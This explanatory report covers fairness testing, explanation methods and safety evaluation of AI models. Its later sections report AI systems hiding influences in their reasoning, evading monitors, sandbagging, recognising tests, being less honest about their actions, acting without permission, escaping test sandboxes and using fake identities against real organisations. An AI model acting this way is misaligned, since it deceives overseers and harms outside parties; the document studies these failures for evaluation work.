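Hiring is a more consequential use, and recent experiments suggest that the bias measured there depends heavily on small details of the test. Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias from a model's hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) repeated such tests with details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates appeared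 despite the instruction not to discriminate. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same paper reports a more robust remedy, which is to find the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralise them while the model is working. This cut the differences to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all, with little loss of performance. The result is encouraging, particularly because the fix worked in realistic settings even though the directions came from simple artificial data. But the method requires access to the inside of the model, which an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have.

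A hiring tool can also pass a bias test because it evaluates candidates poorly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms with matched fictitious résumés. Bias persisted on some, varying with the role and the combination of race and gender. Others looked neutral only because they couldn't tell strong candidates from weak ones. Selecting candidates at random would satisfy demographic parity, so Webster recommends testing for competence and bias together.

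An overall gap between groups, or the lack of one, can also hide how a characteristic such as sex affects scores. *PopResume* (2026) uses résumés that represent the actual population and separates the ways this could happen. A screening model might mark women down directly, or it might reward unbroken careers, which fewer women have. These can call for different remedies, and a direct penalty might not show in the overall gap if another effect offsets it. The study found five patterns of discrimination that overall metrics miss, and found that adding profile photos can create a further risk of direct discrimination.

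None of these experiments shows how much bias there is in actual hiring. *PopResume* acknowledges that a model's true unfairness in realistic hiring generally can't be observed, and may not even be a single measurable quantity. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on hiring, lending and medical triage, says it has not established that the disparities it measures would appear in real cases, because only one practitioner in each field had reviewed its invented ones. Researchers have no outcome to check these tests against, because nobody records who should have got the job.

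### Trade-offs with other properties

Reducing bias can also worsen other properties of a system, and improving those properties can increase bias. In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers to recognise gender in four sets of photographs. They changed the training to improve fairness, privacy, explainability or robustness, and measured the effect on the others.

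The fairness methods improved fairness only for the most biased models. In all other cases, they reduced fairness, explainability and robustness. A company that applies such a method without first measuring bias could therefore make its model worse. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to prevent anyone from identifying individuals in the data, improved privacy but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. Stanford HAI puts the largest loss of accuracy at 33 percentage points.

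The exception was data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. It improved robustness, explainability and accuracy, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. Trade-offs are common, but their size depends heavily on the method.

*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a setting in which institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their data. "Fairness" there means that the model works about equally well for every institution, not that it treats men and women or racial groups equally. Noise added for privacy hurt under-represented institutions most, because they have less data to offset it. Stanford HAI reports that in the Alzheimer's scenario, stronger privacy protection cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals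 with less data.

When Wasif and colleagues tried to make the model fairer by giving more weight to the institutions it served worst, privacy risks rose under methods that protect privacy by adding noise. Methods that use encryption instead did better on both fairness and privacy, but Stanford HAI notes that they needed two to three times as much computing power. A company with a larger budget could therefore avoid some of the trade-off between fairness and privacy.

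A third study in the Stanford HAI chapter is weaker evidence of trade-offs. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models on robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic output. GPT-4 led on the first two, while Llama 2 7B scored highest on avoiding toxic output, at 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B was among the strong models on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the rankings don't show that improving one property made another worse.

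Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews research on every pair among five properties, including fairness, privacy and explainability, and argues that improving one or two in isolation is not enough. A company that has promised all five therefore needs to rerun its fairness tests after adding a privacy measure, even if the part of the system that makes decisions has not changed.

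### How fairness methods answer the four questions

Fairness can be defined precisely for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, but only after someone has chosen among conflicting metrics. A bank that promises decisions "free from unfair bias" has not publicly committed to any of those metrics. Fairness is less clearly defined for language models, because a model can show bias in bedtime stories but not in job interviews, or the reverse.

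The measures for decision systems capture what they are meant to fairly well, because testers can use the decisions that real applicants received. They are less reliable when testers have to estimate which group people belong to, or when nobody knows what would have happened to the people the system refused. For general-purpose language models, the best direct comparison found no link between results on abstract tests and results on realistic tasks. Tests built around a particular use are more promising, but researchers have not yet checked them against real outcomes.

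Two cut-offs are in use for the impact ratio, 0.80 and 0.90. Both are conventions, but a company can use them to decide when to act. The impossibility theorem does not set an acceptable gap in error rates. BBQ has an ideal score of zero but no set score at which a model fails.

Lenders can recompute an impact ratio for each new version of a model, so keeping the ratio current mostly takes effort. But the Upstart monitor's search for a fairer alternative took too long to keep up with new versions. An employer that uses a language model can rerun a realistic hiring test on its current model, but it can't rely on published results for GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have superseded.

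A lender could promise to keep its impact ratio above 0.90 and publish the figure for every version of its model, so outsiders would know whether it had succeeded. A developer that promises an unbiased general-purpose model is making an early commitment, because nobody has settled what "unbiased" would mean across all the model's uses or which result would prove it.

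## Explaining what a model does

People want explanations of a model's output for different reasons. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, and in most jurisdictions has a right to a reason. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) points out that a supervisor also wants to know whether the reason the lender gives is the one that decided the case. An auditor may be checking for the influence of age or race. A developer may be looking for faults, such as reliance on a coincidence in the training data. The same explanation won't suit all of them. A ranking of the most influential inputs might lead the developer to a fault, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much smaller the loan would have to be to be approved.

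Feature attribution, the usual method for credit models, divides a score among the model's inputs. Language models can also write out their reasoning, and interpretability researchers study the computation inside the network.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

The most popular form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In a credit model, the inputs are the players.

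Suppose a model gives each applicant a number of risk points (the figures are invented). A reference applicant with a good income and a small loan scores 0. Putting in the real applicant's lower income alone raises the score to 10, and putting in the real applicant's larger loan alone raises it to 20. With both, the score is 50, because a large loan is riskier on a low income. To divide the 50 points, add the two inputs one at a time in every possible order, note how much each one adds, and take the average:

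| Order | Income adds | Loan size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 40 |
| Loan size first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Income therefore gets 20 points and loan size 30. For any number of inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always 1/2, which gives the simple averages in the table.

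The shares always add up to the full difference in score, and the Shapley value is the only division that meets this and a few other reasonable conditions. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computing power, because the number of groups doubles with each new input. A model with 17 inputs has 131,072 groups. SHAP, the best-known software for calculating Shapley values, therefore often uses a sample of the groups.

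### How the baseline changes the answer

A credit model can't run with the income field missing, so the software fills it in from a reference case, called the baseline. In the example above, the baseline was an applicant with a good income and a small loan. The lender could instead choose a baseline with a small loan and the same low income as the real applicant. That baseline scores 10, which leaves 40 points to explain. Income is the same for both applicants, so it gets 0 points and loan size gets all 40.

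The first explanation compares the applicant with someone who earns more, and the second with someone on the same income, so neither is wrong. For this reason, *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies the method to models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution.

Sometimes the baseline depends on how the developer happened to code the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every input. For the same man and the same prediction, being male contributes 0 if the developer coded men as 0 and −10 if the developer coded men as 1, because the baseline is a man in the first case and a woman in the second.

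Many tools avoid relying on a single baseline by averaging over values from real data, but there are several ways to do this. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that these methods give very different results, so the proof that the Shapley value is unique doesn't settle which version to use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, including age and sex. One version of the Shapley value still gave the ignored inputs some of the credit. An auditor who relied on it might wrongly accuse the developer of basing predictions on patients' sex.

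In a credit model that Pratama and Tseng built from 32,581 loan applications, a record of past default ranked sixteenth in importance among the 17 inputs. Past default still mattered, but mainly through the loan grade, an internal rating that already took it into account. An explanation that left out past default would describe the model accurately but could still mislead the applicant about the decision.

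Even the way the data are grouped can change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and changed only how the explanation represented age. The model used American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important input when given in years, but only the fifth most important when sorted into 12 bands. Putting White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. A lender that wanted to hide its use of age could try several groupings and publish the explanation that made age look least important.

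Such reversals may depend on the data and the grouping. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, also sorted ages into bands. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP value changed considerably while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, however. The explanations may therefore be more reliable for someone who needs only the top few factors than for someone who relies on the exact numbers.

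### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method counted bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against it.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time, even among the most important words. On images, SHAP agreed closely with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. Pratama and Tseng's credit model fell between these extremes. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the input that LIME ranked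 first was only eleventh in SHAP.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Even if all the methods agreed, they could all be wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at questions about how a model behaves. The proof shows that such failures can happen with neural networks and other moderately complex models, but not how common they are. The paper recommends defining the question precisely, because running the model again may then answer it better than an attribution would. For the refused applicant, the lender could enter a smaller loan and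 see whether the decision changes.

### The model's own account

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. It reads like an explanation but may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

They can't easily compare the text with the computation, so a common test is to plant a hint:

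1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark that the user favours option C, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in these cases mentions the hint.

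When a hint changes a model's answer, the model's reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude, the reasoning was faithful in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation was not more reliable. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

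Both models are now old, and later results vary widely. Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used another set of tests and reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training seems to help, but a different study measured 39% for DeepSeek-R1, so a faithfulness rate means little without a description of the test.

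The measured rate also depends on how researchers decide whether a passage mentions the hint. Three automatic classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases in Young's data gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, but final answers may simply be short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint affected it.

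Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it using pairs of questions with opposite answers. A tester might ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. If the model answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument for each, at least one argument can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason did better but were still not entirely faithful.

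A chain of thought can leave things out and still help someone watching for misbehaviour. Developers therefore also measure monitorability, which is whether a monitor can work out what a model did from what it wrote. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor is a second language model that judges, for example, whether a planted change influenced the first model's answer. Its score depends on both catching real cases and avoiding false alarms.

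OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two tests where a planted change shifted Astra's answers and the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. In some other tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to.

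Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

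### Looking inside the network

At each step, the internal state of a language model consists of thousands of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because the network represents many concepts through overlapping combinations of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull these combinations apart:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
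2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations by adding up a few patterns from a very large dictionary. A penalty discourages it from using many patterns at once.
3. They read the passages in which a pattern was most active and give it a label, such as "legal language".
4. They strengthen or suppress the pattern in the original model to see whether the output changes as the label would predict.

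Circuit tracing uses such patterns to explain how a model produced a single answer. Researchers build a stand-in for parts of the model from these patterns, run one prompt through it, and calculate how strongly each active pattern affects later patterns and the final output. They remove the weak links to get a diagram that a person can read. Then they suppress some of the patterns in the original model to test whether the diagram is right. Its developers at Anthropic said in 2025 that the technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

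These dictionaries are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts that a real model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data for which the true patterns were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may be easier or harder than the artificial data, but the result is a reason to doubt that a readable dictionary is complete.

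Another approach is to try the dictionaries on a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used them to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use all the activations directly. The probes were almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single pattern from the dictionary could not learn even the training examples. One based on about 20 patterns did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

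The dictionaries did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples in its data had different formatting, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues still gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, but kept the tool for exploratory work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion and found that simpler methods could also detect faults in datasets. They recall in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against. These experiments test whether autoencoders are useful for classification. Autoencoders may still be better at suggesting what to investigate when a model behaves strangely.

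In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a newer technique, the "Jacobian lens," in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a model's activations affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Researchers can then take the activations at one moment and see which concepts the model is close to expressing.

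Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain holds the small part of mental activity that people can report and reason with. The J-space lies in a band of the model's middle layers, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who discussed the work with one of its authors. The technology vendor Apolo says the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in activations. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the J-space explains, because a small part of the activity could still have a large effect on answers.

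If independent researchers confirm the findings, the lens could help reveal a concept that influences an answer but never appears in the written reasoning. It would not give a complete explanation, because most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space.

### A convincing explanation that was wrong

Few applicants could make sense of a table of Shapley values, so some lenders may be tempted to have a language model turn it into prose. Pratama and Tseng tested this on their credit model. They combined SHAP and LIME scores, passed the top factors to a small language model, and told it to describe how those factors affected the risk. They then checked its text against the scores.

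In the case examined, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The written explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and reason for borrowing. It was fluent, correctly described the risk as high, and would probably have satisfied a busy loan officer.

According to the scores, however, the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing had all slightly reduced the risk. The explanation had reversed three of the four effects that Pratama and Tseng could check. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which had raised the risk about three times as much as any other factor. An applicant who trusted the explanation might have tried to earn more instead of taking the obvious step of asking for a smaller loan.

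This is one case with an outdated model of 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does show that a language model can write a wrong explanation even when given the right facts and strict instructions. Pratama and Tseng suggest automatically checking that the finished text names only factors from the list, gets their direction right, and includes the most important one. This explanation would have failed all three checks. But even an explanation that passed could mislead if the scores behind it were unreliable, as they were in this credit model. The scores combined two methods that ranked the factors differently, and income raised the risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest.

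### How explanation methods answer the four questions

| | Feature attribution | Stated reasoning | Looking inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target defined? | Yes, once someone has fixed the question and the baseline | Yes for planted hints, but not for reasoning in general | Only for specific tasks, since nobody knows the full set of concepts in a real model |
| Does the measure track it? | Partly: it can credit unused inputs and miss indirect effects | Partly: rates change with the hints and the classifier | Weakly for autoencoders, while simple probes did very well on one task |
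| Is there a result that counts as good enough? | No agreed cut-off | No agreed cut-off | No agreed cut-off |
| Does it work on current models, in time? | Yes for credit models | Yes, though newer models may write down less to examine | Partly: it requires access to the model's internals and often new training for each model |

OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't specify a number for that limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a 2027 goal for interpretability, but with current methods there is no agreed way to tell whether a developer has found enough of what is inside a model.

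Credit models are the easiest to explain because a lender can rerun them with different inputs. The lender could promise to tell every refused applicant whether it would have approved a smaller loan, and an auditor could check each answer. NatWest Group's principle that AI decisions should be explainable to customers is much broader. A customer given a list of factors but no baseline can't tell whether the bank compared them with a richer applicant or with someone on the same income.

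## Testing whether a model is safe

An auditor can check a lender's explanation by running the credit model again with a smaller loan. Safety is harder to check because the harm, such as an untrained person using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, may never have happened. Evaluators have to test something less dangerous and infer the risk of that harm from the result.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) uses the term only for tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and treats tests of ability separately. Developers use both kinds of test when deciding whether to release a model.

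### From a threat to a verdict

Take the fear that AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus. An evaluation of this risk has five steps:

1. Name the harm, including who would cause it and how. A lone amateur needs different help from a state laboratory.
2. Choose a task that stands in for the harm. Evaluators can't ask anyone to make a dangerous virus, so they set questions about laboratory work or have volunteers practise the techniques on safer materials.
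3. Draw out the model's best performance. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools, and often switch off the filters that block dangerous answers. Without this step, a low score might only mean that the testers tried less hard than an attacker would.
4. Compare the result with a threshold.
5. Decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Capability thresholds are often descriptions instead of scores. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Someone has to judge whether test results meet either description. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model with High capability.

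A developer can also compare a model with its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model had regressed, being less honest with users about what it had done and pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. This comparison doesn't need an absolute cut-off, but a model that improves on an unsafe predecessor may still be unsafe.

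### Four kinds of test

Ability tests measure what a model can do at its best. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, uses questions written by experts. A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance.

Behavioural tests measure how a model responds to risky requests. Anthropic sends its models single messages about suicide and self-harm, some clearly dangerous, some harmless and some ambiguous. Three models from late 2025 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the clearly dangerous messages. Defining "appropriately" is the hard part. A model that refused every question on the subject would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed directing to help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model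 complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for example through role-play or misleading instructions. This can prove that a weakness exists, but testers who find none have shown only that they couldn't find one in the time they had.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. It is the most direct measure of the difference AI makes, but also the slowest and most expensive of these tests.

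A good result on one safety test may not carry over to another. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses 2,304 prompts to compare what models say in a chat with what they do when they can operate software tools. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in words but carried it out anyway through a tool. In some cases, a model carried out as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A company that tested such a model only in chat would overestimate how safe it was as an agent.

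### What a clean result proves

If a model passes every trial in a behavioural test, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate, and this limit depends on the number of trials.

Let p be the share of requests on which the model fails, and let testers draw n requests independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

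(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for chatbots that play a companion, uses 1,300 simulated conversations at each of four lengths. If a model passed all 1,300 at one length, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/1,300, or about 0.23%. A service with a million similar conversations a day could still have up to about 2,300 failures daily. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure.

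Those trials would also have to resemble real use. Three million rewordings of the same question are not independent, because a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. In its guidance on evaluations, Anthropic says testers should access a model in a way that matches the product they are making claims about, so a test through the programming interface is a poor guide to a consumer chatbot. Its own tests on suicide and self-harm leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model. Anthropic does this to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly, but the scores therefore describe the model better than they describe the product.

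The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Other AI models now do much of the grading, and Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that such a grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. Graders can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models for resistance to attack and found that in one scenario they performed on a par with its own o3 model, but only after it accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

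The bound doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who keeps looking for a request that works instead of picking requests at random. MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate safety ratings, repeated its tests in 2025 with prompts designed to get around models' safeguards. Most of the models scored worse than they had under normal use.

### When a model passes the quick tests

Tests of ability used to give developers a simple argument for safety. If a model couldn't answer basic questions about virology, it could hardly guide a novice through making a virus. Once a model can answer them, that argument no longer works, but the correct answers don't prove that the model could guide a novice to success. The novice also needs materials, equipment and manual skill, none of which a written test measures.

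Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, though it can't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company put stricter safeguards in place as a precaution, but it says its own uncertainty has made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

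The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar view of the biology tests that developers use. It found that these tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. It still thought that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, and that answering the sceptics would probably require experiments with people doing physical work.

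### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

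For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no guidance and had to work out the procedures and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

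Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner on average. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21.

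To make better use of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI, this implies that about 14% would succeed with it, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the success rates were, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

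The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make a typical novice several times as likely to succeed at tasks like these. The same models did very well on written biology tests, and anyone relying on those scores alone would probably have expected a larger effect.

The trial can't show how much a more skilled user would gain. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, a problem that later models might not share. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show whether anyone could complete a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

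Even a precise estimate would not have settled whether the model was safe, because experts have not agreed on how much uplift is too much. A 1.4-fold increase might be tolerable if almost nobody could succeed without help, but alarming if many people could almost succeed on their own.

Timing is another problem. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Anthropic says more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

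### Models that recognise tests

A test of a model's behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, and such actions became much rarer in tests. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and recognising this made them less likely to act covertly. The improvement might therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

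Newer models have the same problem. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour, and that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe (described in Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging, so a low score would not be reliable evidence that it lacks those abilities. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its methods for measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

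Researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a related concern when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage. METR thought the model could in theory do some harmful reasoning "instinctively", without the tests making this obvious. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that becomes weaker as models improve.

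### Longer conversations and longer tasks

Many tests consist of a single message, but people who want harmful information often approach it gradually. Kumari cites an example from Anthropic's November paper in which a user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, so that the user's messages can respond to the tested model's answers. It also recommends failing the tested model if any of its responses is inappropriate.

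*CompanionSafe* uses a similar set-up with conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, even if the user never escalates. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail at least once in about 7% of seven-turn conversations. A user who adds pressure at each turn could raise that figure.

Models that work alone for long periods have more opportunities to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that some employees used for long-running tasks, and that failed in ways the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. The company found the failures while few people had access, which is a good argument for releasing models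 gradually.

### When the test environments failed

Testers assess a model's dangerous abilities in isolated environments so that nothing the model does can affect the outside world. In 2026, this isolation failed several times. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models got out by using a previously unknown software flaw.

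The disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

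A third set of incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given models internet access. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence of actual harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs of its Mythos 5 model.

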